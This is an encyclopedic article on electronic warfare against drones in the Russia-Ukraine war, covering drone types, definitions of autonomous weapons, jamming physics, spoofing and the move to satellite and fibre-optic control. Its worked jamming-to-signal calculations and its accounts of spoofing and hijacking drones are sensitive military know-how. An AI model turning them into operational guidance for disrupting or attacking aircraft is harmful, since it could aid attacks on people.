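# Electronic warfare in Ukraine and the move to autonomous drones

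## What a drone attack needs from a human pilot

Electronic warfare is the use of radio energy to disrupt, deceive or locate an enemy's electronic systems, together with the defence against it. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies have directed much of this effort at drones. A drone can depend on an operator link, a pair of radio channels that carry the pilot's commands up and video down. It may also depend on satellite navigation, which works out its position using signals from systems such as the American GPS or the Russian GLONASS. Jamming can break either connection by transmitting noise or other signals so that a receiver cannot recover the signal it needs. Russian and Ukrainian engineers have responded in several ways, including handing part of the pilot's work to software on board, though which part differs greatly between weapons.

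### The main types of drone

The FPV ("first-person view") drone is the most common attack drone at the front. It has four propellers and a forward-facing camera, and its pilot sees the camera's picture through goggles. Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who spent six months on a volunteer FPV team in the Donbas, described the drones in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) as seven to 12 inches a side, and said most fly straight into the target with up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, put the average price at $200 to $1,000 and the range at five to 15 kilometres in *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a CSIS public panel. Crews also fit the same frame with a bomb release, extra sensors or a radio relay. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine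 battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), a Ukrainian tank platoon commander, whose own tank is hidden under webbing, said that armour no longer enters open fields because of the drones.

A loitering munition is a one-way attack drone that can circle and wait before it strikes. Jajcay found that FPV drones, whose design comes from racing, cannot really hover, fly slowly or linger above a target. Russia's best-known loitering munitions are the Lancet and the KYB. Samuel Bendett, the Russia specialist on the CSIS panel, said their ranges run from 15 or 20 kilometres up to 70. The American Switchblade is also a loitering munition. Jajcay rated such weapons as more precise, easier to use and harder to jam than FPV drones, but more expensive.

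Middle-strike drones are fixed-wing attack drones used against supply lines and rear positions beyond FPV range. Ukrainska Pravda's *Hitting the rear and easing the load on HIMARS* (2025) reports that Ukrainian engineers began building them as a partial substitute for HIMARS, the American rocket launcher, and that their warheads weigh up to 100 kilograms. The class has no agreed range limits. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian mid-range drones are consistently wiping out Russian air defences* (2026) puts the upper limit at 250 kilometres from the front. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine to intensify middle strike drone campaign* gives a range of 20 to 300 kilometres, and Reuters' *Ukrainian mid-range strikes deal double blow to Russia's war effort* gives 30 to 180. In the Reuters story, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces used "middle strikes" for attacks at up to 2,000 kilometres.

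The Shahed is an Iranian long-range attack drone that Russia received in 2022 and now builds itself under the name Geran. Bendett said that it has a range of several hundred to over 1,500 kilometres and costs $20,000 to $70,000, depending on the version, and that Russia can launch several hundred at once. Defence Connect's *Lessons from the Ukrainian front lines* quotes two researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, on daily Geran strikes against training bases, airfields and infrastructure. In March 2026 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, also identified Shaheds within 20 kilometres of the front, where FPV drones are normally used. Euromaidan Press reported that Russia used them there for their heavier payload.

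### One attack, task by task

An attack with any of these weapons involves the same seven tasks, though people may do some of them before launch. When a pilot flies an FPV drone by hand, the tasks depend on radio as follows.

| Task | Who does it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Navigate to the area | Pilot, with a navigator's directions | Operator link |
| Search for targets | Reconnaissance crew, then the pilot | Operator link of each drone |
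| Identify what the camera shows | Pilot and others watching the video | Operator link |
| Choose the target | Commander before launch, or pilot in flight | Neither before launch; operator link in flight |
| Decide to attack | Duty officer or pilot | Neither before launch; operator link in flight |
| Steer the final approach | Pilot | Operator link |
| Check the result | Usually the crew of a second drone | That drone's operator link |

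Satellite navigation is missing from the last column because the drones in Jajcay's unit had no receiver for it. To save money, they also had no compass or inertial navigation system (which tracks a vehicle's movement from its own accelerations). Jajcay added that jamming would often have made GPS useless anyway. The pilot navigated by knowing the terrain and listening to a navigator, who could usually watch both the FPV video and the pictures from other drones tracking the target. In good conditions, a strike took about 15 minutes from the request. A drone flying to a point several hundred kilometres away needs its position from satellites or some substitute, because a pilot and navigator can't guide it that far by recognising the terrain. It may need no operator link at all if the target is a building whose coordinates the planners already have.

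Most of the search for a target happens before the FPV drone takes off. The New Republic's *Inside the Lives of Ukraine's Tired, Determined Drone Pilots* follows a reconnaissance crew whose flights can last hours and who call their drone back when low cloud spoils the view. In the vast majority of sorties by Jajcay's team, a mortar or a drone-dropped munition had already hit the target by the time the team received a request, but the pilot still had to find it again in a narrow, moving camera view.

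To identify the target, the pilot must judge whether that picture shows a tank or a decoy, a soldier or a farmer. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional debate, describes pilots working quickly and under stress with a compressed, two-dimensional image. It cites findings that United Nations monitors published in 2025, that FPV pilots had struck people on bicycles, in buses and in ambulances. The essay attributes such errors partly to the poor image and partly to the lack of a second trained person to confirm the target. But the monitors judged that some of the strikes may have been deliberate, and a sharper image would not have prevented those.

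Choosing a target and deciding to attack it are separate acts, and armies have traditionally assigned both to someone other than the person who fires. In a mortar unit, an observer picks the target, checks it against the rules of engagement and calls for fire, and the crew carries out the order. An FPV drone pilot can do all of this alone within seconds. Some Ukrainian units have separated these roles again, with a reconnaissance operator reporting a target to the duty officer, who orders a separate pilot to strike. The Cove essay describes this arrangement as the exception and says it breaks down when the tempo rises or an unplanned target appears, but it gives no count of units and bases its account of the procedure on one operator's description from October 2024. If the target is chosen and the attack decided before launch, neither step needs radio contact with the attacking drone. If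 the pilot does both in flight, they depend on the quality of the video.

A drone attack is most fragile during the final approach, when the drone needs the finest steering but tends to lose its link to the pilot, even without enemy jamming. The pilot may be up to 10 kilometres away, and as the drone descends, trees, buildings and the ground come between its antenna and the pilot's. Jajcay called this unreliable link by far the greatest obstacle to using FPV drones well. His pilots sometimes worked around it by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and letting momentum carry it in after they had lost control. This works tolerably against a vehicle but badly against a doorway.

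Checking the result usually takes a second observer, because the impact destroys the drone's camera. *Eyes in the Sky*, an account of the same crew that The New Republic followed, describes a winged attack drone diving at a half-hidden artillery gun. The screen goes dead before impact, and after a wait, one of the men guesses that the drone overshot by perhaps 100 metres. Even when a drone reaches its target, the warhead may not explode. Jajcay kept statistics on his unit's flights and found that this happened in about 10 percent of them.

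### What makes a weapon autonomous

Autonomy is easiest to understand by looking at which of the seven tasks the machine performs. Software that takes over navigation relieves the pilot of a long and tiring job but leaves every judgement about the target to people. Terminal guidance, or last-mile guidance, flies the drone on its final approach to an object that a person has already marked. Automatic target recognition detects and classifies possible targets in the camera image, which covers searching and part of identifying. A drone can have any one of these functions without the others. Under most definitions, it is an autonomous weapon only if software also chooses the target and goes ahead with the attack.

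The most widely quoted definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense. Its directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines one as a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The wording dates from 2012, except that the 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. The change means little, since the glossary defines an operator as a person.

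Under the same directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Pentagon includes terminal guidance in this category, along with software that tracks targets, identifies them or alerts the operator to them, provided the operator keeps control over which ones to attack. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. If a pilot marks one tank on the screen and the drone flies itself into it, the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the same drone is sent to hit any tank of that model it finds, the weapon is autonomous, because the operator has chosen only a type of target and the drone selects the individual tank.

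Under the directive, whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous can depend on how soldiers use it as well as on its design. Some older homing missiles, for example, may lock on to a target only after launch, when nobody is watching through the seeker. The directive still treats such a missile as semi-autonomous if the crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on.

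A weapon has a human in the loop if someone must approve each attack, and a human on the loop if an attack goes ahead unless the person supervising it steps in. Neither phrase is in the directive's glossary, but American targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon revised in April 2026, draws a similar contrast. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes it as describing current systems "in which a human initiates actions" and future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The directive calls a weapon with a human on the loop an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system" and classes it as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, even though a person can stop its attacks. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the supervisor can no longer see the attack or call it off.

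Scholars and governments disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the American approach the "standard view" and note that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share it. They object that it is too broad, since it covers landmines, missile interception systems and missiles that home in on radars, all of which have existed for decades. The Pentagon avoids part of this problem by exempting mines from its directive. What they call the "demanding view" applies the word only to far more capable machines. Britain's defence ministry once required that an autonomous system understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Lundgren and Wood object that a definition built to produce such an answer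 is of little use to anyone else. The American text may also change. AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the president had ordered an updated directive in June. A month later, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### "AI drones" and "autonomous drones"

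In Ukraine the vocabulary is looser still. Ukrainian law and policy define neither autonomy nor autonomous weapons, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers. Ukrainian soldiers and officials often use "autonomous" to mean "unmanned", or to describe a drone with one automatic function, such as navigation. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. It was the first fully unmanned operation of its kind, but people steered the robots remotely throughout.

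"AI drone" is also an inexact term. It often means an ordinary FPV drone with an added module, usually smaller than a bar of soap, that contains a chip with software and sometimes its own camera. One module may recognise vehicles and another may steer the drone over the last stretch to a marked target, and sellers and journalists can fairly call a drone with either module an AI drone. The study also uses "autonomous" in more than one sense. It states that autonomy in the full military sense is not yet present on the Ukrainian battlefield, but elsewhere it describes "fully autonomous flight" from takeoff to landing. Both statements can be true because a drone can fly itself without choosing whom to attack.

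Official announcements also need careful reading. *Middle-strike operations*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes drones that can "operate autonomously" in the last kilometres, scan the terrain and identify targets independently. It leaves open whether a person then chooses among the targets and approves the strike, which determines whether the drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

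### From bought quadcopters to guidance software

Ukrainian soldiers fighting in the Donbas from 2014 bought commercial quadcopters from the Chinese company DJI for reconnaissance, often with their own money. Improvised use of such drones spread quickly in 2022. Both armies began using FPV drones late that year, and by 2023 both depended on them, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Jamming grew dense over 2023 and 2024 as the drones multiplied. When Jajcay arrived at the front in 2024, both sides jammed so extensively that his team sometimes could not fly its drones for hours while its own army's jammers were running. Ukrainian forces began buying drones with guidance software that same year. Bondar told the CSIS panel in May 2025 that AI on these drones served mainly to overcome jamming and spoofing, the sending of false signals that a receiver accepts as real. She said that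 because the software was hard to develop, Ukrainian engineers had also connected drones to their pilots by cable, which was a much simpler way to avoid jamming.

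## How jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot

A drone's radio receiver picks up everything that arrives on its frequency, including both the pilot's signal and the jammer's noise. The pilot keeps control as long as the receiver can separate the two. This depends on how strong each signal is when it arrives, and therefore largely on how far each has travelled.

### The jamming-to-signal ratio

Engineers describe this contest with the jamming-to-signal ratio, or J/S, which is the power reaching a receiver from the jammer divided by the power reaching it from the transmitter it is meant to hear. In free space, with nothing nearby to block or reflect the waves, doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power. If the jammer and the transmitter have equal antennas and spread their power over the same bandwidth (the range of frequencies a signal occupies), the ratio is:

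J/S = (jammer power / transmitter power) × (transmitter distance / jammer distance)²

Both distances are measured to the receiver. The wavelength cancels out, and so does the effect of the receiver's antenna if it picks up both signals equally well. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, a set of course slides, gives the inverse ratio, signal over jamming. It also multiplies each transmitter's power by the gain of its antenna, a measure of how strongly the antenna concentrates power in one direction. Aiming a directional antenna at the drone therefore helps a jammer as much as a more powerful transmitter would.

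Suppose a pilot's control transmitter sends 1 watt from 5 kilometres away, and a 10-watt jammer stands 250 metres from the drone. The jammer has 10 times the power and is 20 times closer, so the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) is 10 × 20², or 4,000. That is 36 decibels (dB), on a scale where every 10 dB is a factor of ten.

Many receivers still work when the jamming is stronger than the signal. An exercise in the Academy's slides assumes a radio link that works until the jamming is about 17 times as strong as the signal. If the drone's receiver in the example tolerates jamming 100 times as strong (20 dB), and the pilot stays 5 kilometres from the drone, the pilot loses control when the drone is about 1.6 kilometres from the jammer. Doubling the jammer's power would extend that radius by only about 40 percent. If the pilot were half as far from the drone, the radius would be halved.

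In *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, Warrington (2022) argues that jamming crews pay too little attention to the distance between the two radios whose link they want to jam. The article calculates a "parity distance", the farthest a transmitter can be from a receiver and still match the jammer's strength there. If the transmitter is any closer, its signal starts to "burn through" the jamming. For two ground radios and a jammer 4 kilometres from one of them, the parity distance is 2.5 kilometres. Moving the jammer 1 kilometre closer reduces it to 1.9 kilometres.

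Warrington's figures account for reflections from the ground, which the free-space formula ignores. Close to the ground, reflected waves interfere with the direct ones and power falls with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to a sixteenth. Warrington applies this rule beyond roughly 1 kilometre for antennas no higher than five metres. Under this rule, with the pilot's and jammer's antennas at equal height, the pilot would lose control of the drone in the example 2.8 kilometres from the jammer instead of 1.6. *A Robust UAV-Based Approach for Power-Modulated Jammer Localization Using DoA* (2024) uses a more general formula, in which the exponent changes with the surroundings and a random term represents obstacles, terrain and weather. A jammer's radius therefore varies with conditions, even against one model of drone.

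### Matching the drone's frequency

A jammer is most effective when it puts its full power on the frequencies the drone is using. A spot jammer does this by transmitting noise on one frequency, which works well if its crew knows the drone's frequency and the drone stays on it. Skydio, an American drone maker, told CSIS that its X2 drone used fixed frequencies because it followed US military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern. In Ukraine in 2022, Russian jamming broke the X2's links and shortened its range.

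If the crew doesn't know the frequency, it can jam a whole band at once, a method called barrage jamming. This puts less power on the link, which the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Attack*, a course reading, calls a "dilution penalty". If the 10-watt jammer in the example spreads its power evenly over 100 times the link's bandwidth, only 0.1 watts falls on the link. At 250 metres, J/S drops from 36 dB to 16 dB, and the pilot keeps control to within about 160 metres of the jammer.

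A sweep jammer instead moves its full power quickly from one frequency to the next. According to *UAV Traffic Management* (2022), a survey of drone communications, it disrupts a wider channel than a spot jammer of about the same power but lets some data through. The survey also describes a test by Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec of a jammer designed around the signal format of the link it attacks. Against two common remote-control systems, this jammer had 2.4 and 5.7 times the range of a sweep jammer of the same power. In free space, a sweep jammer would need about 6 and 32 times as much power to match those ranges.

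### Why commands and video fail in different places

The textbook *EW 102* points out that jamming affects only receivers, and the link between pilot and drone has one at each end. The receiver for the pilot's commands is on the drone. As the drone approaches a target with a jammer beside it, the jamming signal it receives gets stronger, while the pilot's signal usually gets weaker. The video receiver is near the pilot, so a jammer can disrupt the picture only if its signal reaches the pilot's position.

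A small jammer beside the target has difficulty jamming the video, because the jammer is about as far from the pilot as the drone is. If the drone in the example sends its video with 1 watt, the 10-watt jammer's signal is only 10 times as strong as the video at the pilot's receiver, or 10 dB stronger. To match the 36 dB advantage it has at the drone, the jammer would need 4,000 watts with equal antennas. Hills and trees may also block a ground jammer's signal from reaching the pilot.

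In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen reports from a Ukrainian drone workshop he visited in January 2026 that Russian jammers such as the Silok scan broad ranges of frequencies from elevated positions well behind the front. FPV drones mostly send analogue video, which is easy to detect and overpower. An engineer at the workshop told him that the Russians were trying to blind the pilot rather than take over the drone. The jamming turns the pilot's picture to static. Schwennesen found that Ukrainian control links had become highly resistant to jamming by then, but video remained an acute weakness for both armies.

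Jamming can cut the command link or the video link while the other keeps working. If the command link fails first, the pilot watches the drone stop responding. A drone that loses video first still responds to commands, but the pilot can't see where to steer and, if it is an FPV drone without navigation equipment, has little else to go by.

A drone's response to losing contact with its pilot depends on its programming. The Kyiv Independent's *The Invisible War*, an account of electronic warfare from the first two years of the full-scale war, describes Ukrainian drones crashing, landing on the spot or, at best, returning to base. A more autonomous drone may continue its mission, as *UAV Traffic Management* notes.

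### Jammers beside the target and behind the front

CSIS describes two Russian jamming methods. Portable jammers stop drones on their final approach, within about 200 to 300 metres of a valuable asset. Long-range jamming uses large generators and specialised equipment to disrupt links over a much wider area.

According to *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), a RUSI report based mainly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and staff officers, Russia had about one major electronic warfare system for every 10 kilometres of front in the war's second year. These systems were usually some 7 kilometres behind the line and aimed mostly at drones. Ukrainian forces also believed that every platoon of Russian line infantry had at least one smaller anti-drone system, typically with a directional jammer.

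The formula shows why the rear systems need so much power. If a drone at the front line is 5 kilometres from its pilot and 7 kilometres from the jammer, the jammer needs nearly 200 watts on exactly the right frequencies to reach 20 dB against a 1-watt control transmitter, and far more if it has to cover a whole band. That power lets the jammer disrupt a drone long before it reaches its target. Height extends the jammer's reach further. Watling and Reynolds report that Russian helicopters with jamming equipment could disrupt Ukrainian command communications at greater depth than comparable systems on the ground.

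Published ranges are difficult to compare. The Kyiv Independent gives 1 to 3 kilometres for a Ukrainian anti-drone gun made by Kvertus, several times the bubble that CSIS describes, and up to 10 kilometres for "trench" systems that protect small groups of soldiers. These figures need not conflict, because the radius depends on how far away the pilot is, and that distance isn't given for any of them. The newspaper also gives 300 kilometres for Russia's Krasukha-4, but that system is built mainly for a different target, radar, so the figure is a poor guide to its range against FPV drones.

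Very small jammers can work if they get close enough. At 10 metres from the drone in the example, 16 milliwatts would produce the same ratio of 4,000. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian jamming drone downs Russian Molniya-2 without a shot (video)* (2025) describes a possible case. In the video, a Russian Molniya-2 attack drone loses control as a Ukrainian FPV drone approaches. The Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi concluded that the FPV drone was carrying a jammer, though the video doesn't show what caused the loss of control.

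Running a jammer is also risky for its crew, since a powerful transmitter can reveal its position. RUSI's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* found that by August 2025, Russian forces were increasingly using drones to search systematically for Ukrainian electronic warfare positions, drone pilots, radars and command posts.

### False commands and drones held in place

An electronic warfare unit can impersonate a drone's pilot instead of drowning out the pilot's signal. For *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, Laichter and Moroziuk (2026) spoke to an officer with the call sign "Secret", whose unit handles electronic warfare for Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defence Brigade. He said his soldiers pose as the original operator and send Russian drones false commands. For a time, they told drones to reconnect. A drone that received this command dropped its link to its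 own controller, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground.

Hijacking or spoofing a drone requires a signal in a form that the drone accepts. In *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics*, Yu, Kolotylo and colleagues (2025) point out that the wireless links between drones and their command centres are not inherently secure. It is less clear how often armies succeed in exploiting this. The equipment that Watling and Reynolds found in Russian platoons in 2023 usually included antenna arrays for hijacking drones. Three years later, Schwennesen wrote that an enemy could in theory spoof the predictable frequency changes of Ukrainian control links, but that Russian units seemed far better at jamming with broadband noise.

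Secret's unit also exploits drones that turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Such a drone turns around when his soldiers jam it and heads forward again when they stop, so they can keep it circling until it runs out of fuel. This wouldn't work on an FPV drone with no navigation equipment, because it couldn't find its way back.

Even if a jammer never brings a drone down, it may use up some of the drone's range by making it detour. Secret showed the reporters maps of Russian flight paths before and after his unit set up its system, and said the later flights had begun to go around the position. The maps and the interpretation both come from the unit that operates the jammer.

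### Other ways to lose the link

A pilot whose screen goes blank can't always tell whether a jammer caused it. Some guidance modules help by showing the strength of the received signal and its ratio to noise. On the VGI-9, a Ukrainian module that CSIS examined, jamming pushes the signal-to-noise ratio close to zero or below, whereas a hill blocking the link weakens the signal itself. Jamming crews can't see the receiver they are attacking, and Warrington warns that they may report a disrupted link when the signal is in fact overcoming the jamming.

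Terrain and the radio horizon, the limit beyond which the ground blocks a signal, cut many links even without jamming. The horizon depends on the height of both antennas, and the pilot's signal weakens even before a descending drone drops below it. Under Warrington's ground formula, a drone 5 kilometres from its pilot receives a hundredth as much power at a height of 2 metres as at 20. The signal from a jammer near the target loses much less over its short path, so the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) can rise steeply during the dive even if the jammer's distance hardly changes. Terrain and jamming therefore probably both contribute to many crashes.

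A side's own jammers can also cut off its drones. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, acknowledged to CSIS that friendly jamming often disrupts Ukrainian drones. In the Donbas, Jajcay's team usually got advance notice when the larger jammers were about to start, but infantry and vehicle crews with portable ones often switched them on as soon as they heard a drone, without waiting to learn whose it was. Russian drones couldn't fly through their own side's jamming either. Watling and Reynolds found that Russian crews made little effort to coordinate their jamming with other units and attacked Ukrainian systems aggressively for as long as they were deployed.

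Drones also interfere with one another. In busy sectors, as many as a dozen teams competed for a few frequencies, which Russian drones also used. Jajcay's team sometimes waited half an hour for one to become free. Flying two drones on the same channel usually caused a crash.

Finally, the equipment may be faulty. About a quarter of the drones Jajcay's team received had a defect that kept them on the ground, most often in the radio receiver or the video transmitter. The team usually found these defects while preparing for launch. Batteries sometimes died in flight, and even experienced pilots flew into trees and power lines.

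### How often piloted drones hit

Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed only about 10 to 15 percent of the time (10 to 20 percent in the study's summary), and that highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 percent. These are estimates, without a count of missions or a definition of success. CSIS lists jamming as a cause of failure, along with the difficulty of flying the drone, the limits of radio, and moving targets, but doesn't estimate how much each contributes. The gap between average and skilled pilots suggests that jamming is far from the whole explanation, unless the better pilots are also better at avoiding it.

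Jajcay counted a sortie as successful in his team's statistics from 2024 and 2025 only if the drone reached the intended target, identified it correctly and hit it, and the warhead exploded. His percentages account for most of the sorties.

| Outcome | Share of sorties |
|---|---|
| Hit the intended target and exploded | 43% |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31% |
| Hit, but the warhead failed to explode | About 10% |
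| Lost to Ukrainian jamming without warning | About 3% |
| Failed because of interference from another drone | At least 3% |
| Everything else, by subtraction | Up to about 10% |

If these categories don't overlap, enemy jamming caused a little over half of the failures. Without jamming, the hit rate would have been about 62 percent instead of 43, assuming the jammed sorties would have succeeded as often as the rest. Jajcay thought the losses to jamming were higher than necessary, because commanders sometimes insisted on flights into areas where Russian jammers were almost certainly running.

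The 43 percent excludes missions the team turned down because of weather, technical problems or electronic interference. Counting these as failures, Jajcay put the success rate at 20 to 30 percent, which implies that the team declined roughly a third to a half of all requests. He doesn't say how many of those refusals were due to jamming, so the 31 percent understates its full effect. He also gives no total number of sorties, and his figures cover one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting. Most of its targets had already been hit by another weapon, so the hit rate is little evidence of how well FPV drones perform against undamaged targets.

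Watling and Reynolds of RUSI estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine's army as a whole was losing about 10,000 drones a month. Business Insider's *Ukraine is losing 10,000 drones a month to Russian electronic-warfare systems* (2023) attributed all these losses to electronic warfare in its headline, but Watling and Reynolds had written only that Russian interference was "contributing to" losses on this scale. Their footnote cites three interviews, one with an officer on Ukraine's General Staff, and they describe their report as reportage rather than academic analysis.

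Watling and Reynolds's estimate covers drones in general and doesn't separate those lost to jamming from those that soldiers shot down or that crashed for other reasons. It also can't be converted into a loss rate per mission without the number of flights. The sentence just before the estimate concerns interference with navigation, so even the losses due to electronic warfare may have resulted as much from disrupted satellite signals as from a jammed operator link. Watling and Reynolds also don't say whether they counted an attack drone that blew itself up on its target as a loss.

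## Ways to resist jamming that keep the pilot in control

To counter jamming, engineers can move the link between pilot and drone to other frequencies, strengthen its signal, shorten the distance it covers, send it through a satellite, or replace the radio with a fiber-optic cable. With each of these methods, a person rather than software can still steer the drone until impact.

### Moving to other frequencies

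A frequency-hopping radio changes channel many times a second in an order shared by the transmitter and receiver, so a jammer that stays on one channel disrupts only a small part of the transmission. Schwennesen saw Ukrainian control software in January 2026, called MILELRS, and its companion MILBETA, which are adapted from civilian drone software. They show the pilot any jamming as it happens, switch channels automatically and can work with several receivers. They run on ordinary commercial parts, which keeps them cheap.

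When drones use a wider range of frequencies, the jamming side bears more of the burden than the drone side. Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works* describes the experience of Ihor Shutyi, who commands the electronic warfare company of Ukraine's 56th Brigade. In early 2024, jammers mounted on his brigade's pickups made Russian FPV drones drop in front of the vehicles, and a single module for the 900 MHz band was enough. By spring, the drones were using frequencies anywhere from 750 to 1,050 MHz. A jammer needed four or five modules by summer and seven by autumn. Seven 50-watt modules drew more power than a pickup's generator could supply, and infantry could barely carry them. Shutyi describes one brigade, but any jammer that must cover more bands faces the same problem.

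The analogue video link is harder to protect. According to Schwennesen, Ukrainian engineers move it above 7 gigahertz or into the Ku band, where it is hard to distinguish from satellite traffic. Digital video resists jamming better and gives a clearer picture, but it costs more and has a longer delay. A delay of 100 milliseconds instead of 20 can make an FPV pilot miss, so most crews at the front still fly with analogue video.

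Skydio had to redesign its drones after Russian jamming defeated its X2, which used fixed frequencies. CSIS found that Skydio also connected its drones to Delta, the Ukrainian defence ministry's battlefield software, as the military increasingly expects its suppliers to do.

### Aiming the signal and relaying it

A directional antenna concentrates the pilot's power on the drone. In the earlier example, a pilot with a 1-watt transmitter loses control of a drone 5 kilometres away when it comes within 1.6 kilometres of a 10-watt jammer. An antenna that makes the signal 10 times as strong in the drone's direction cuts that distance to about 500 metres. However, the crew must keep the antenna pointed at the drone, and the antenna can't send a signal through a hill. A directional antenna on the pilot's receiver shuts out jamming from the sides and rear, but not from a jammer beside the target,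 which lies in the same direction as the drone.

Ukrainian crews began with simple improvements to commercial quadcopters. In 2022 they added signal amplifiers, remote antennas and second batteries, according to *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026). By autumn, the modified quadcopters flew up to 10.5 kilometres.

A relay drone receives the pilot's signal and retransmits it from closer to the target. If it hovers 500 metres from the attack drone and also transmits at 1 watt, the pilot in the example keeps control until the attack drone is about 160 metres from the jammer. From high up, the relay also has a clear line of sight over trees and buildings that block a signal from the ground. The crew has to fly a second aircraft and find more room on crowded frequencies. Retransmitting analogue video also degrades the picture somewhat.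 If Russian soldiers shoot down the relay, the pilot loses control of the attack drone as well.

Ukrainian engineers also use the enemy's mobile phone network as a relay. A drone with a cellular modem can take commands and return video over the internet anywhere with coverage. Schwennesen cites Operation Spider's Web, the Ukrainian security service's covert drone attack deep inside Russia on June 1, 2025, as an example. The Kremlin has since restricted mobile internet. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* found that the restrictions inconvenienced ordinary Russians but had no apparent effect on the drones.

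### Satellite links

A drone carrying a Starlink terminal exchanges commands and video with its pilot by satellite, so neither distance nor terrain cuts the pilot off. "You could even fly it from a café in Kyiv," the drone manufacturer Oleksiy Babenko said in Militarnyi's *Starlink Becomes Cheaper Than Coil of Fiber Optic Cable for Controlling Drones*. He put the price of a terminal at about 18,000 hryvnias (about $420 at the exchange rate he used). Rob Lee, an American specialist on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that Starlink is almost impossible to jam.

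The company that runs the network can still cut the connection. In February 2023, SpaceX restricted the use of Starlink to control attack drones (Kuragina, *Tethered to Starlink*, 2026). It later offered Starshield, a military service sold under government contracts, mainly to the Pentagon.

Russian units also got Starlink terminals through third countries. In late 2025, Russia's Rubikon drone unit used them to hit moving vehicles on the highway from Pokrovsk to Dnipro, the Ukrainian army's main supply route in the western Donbas, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). Ukraine's defence ministry appealed to SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk. Within a week, terminals in Ukraine began losing their connection above 72 kilometres an hour, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Starlink* (2026). That is too slow for most fixed-wing drones, but Ukrainian drones with access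 to Starshield could keep flying. SpaceX then limited service in Ukraine to terminals on a register of verified devices, which shut out the Russian ones, according to Fakti.bg's *Satellite War*. Lee called the loss game-changing for Russia.

Ukraine had the same experience in October 2026. On the night of October 14, Starshield terminals began to lose their signal above 160 kilometres an hour, and the next day the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 before rising again. One Ukrainian commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night. Kuragina cites Oko Gora, a project that tracks the war from open sources, which recorded 71 percent fewer hits on Russian equipment that day than the average for the previous month. A single day's count is weak evidence of the lasting effect, and part of the drop must have come from crews keeping their drones on the ground once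 they heard of the problem. The limits ended on October 24, but on November 12, President Zelensky announced that they were back along the whole front and over occupied territory.

Accounts differ on who gave the order. Ekonomim's *Savaşta Starlink krizi* cites a Reuters report in which two American officials and one Western official said it came from the White House. Donald Trump denied making the decision, and Musk said the US government controls Starshield.

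Satellite control has other limits. Starlink doesn't operate over Russia, so Ukrainian pilots can't use it to guide drones there. Enemy forces can also attack the drone itself. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) includes a frame from a Russian video showing a Starlink-equipped Ukrainian Hornet drone in an interceptor's sights. Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet, whose first satellites went up in March and July 2026. Ukrainian military intelligence told Reuters in November that Russian drones were already using it, though it could not yet cover Ukraine continuously.

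### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of glass fibre that unwinds as it flies. The fibre carries the pilot's commands to the drone and a sharp picture back, so there is no radio link to jam. Because the spool is on the drone rather than on the ground, the fibre mostly lies where it falls instead of dragging behind.

Kostiuk and colleagues write that Ukrainian engineers experimented with fiber-optic drones from 2022 but struggled to produce them in quantity. They date Russia's expansion of production to November 2024. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* dates the first large-scale use to August 2024, after Ukrainian troops had crossed into Russia's Kursk region. Those troops depended on one supply route, between Sumy and Sudzha, which Russian pilots could watch without fear of jamming. Ukraine lost 25 percent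 more vehicles in Kursk than Russia did, and it withdrew in March 2025. The Atlantic Council calls that ratio unprecedented and attributes it partly to the drones. Its evidence for how heavily Russia concentrated them in Kursk is strike footage that Russian war bloggers chose to publish. Shutyi, writing from the Ukrainian side, also says that Ukraine's forces had nothing to counter them with.

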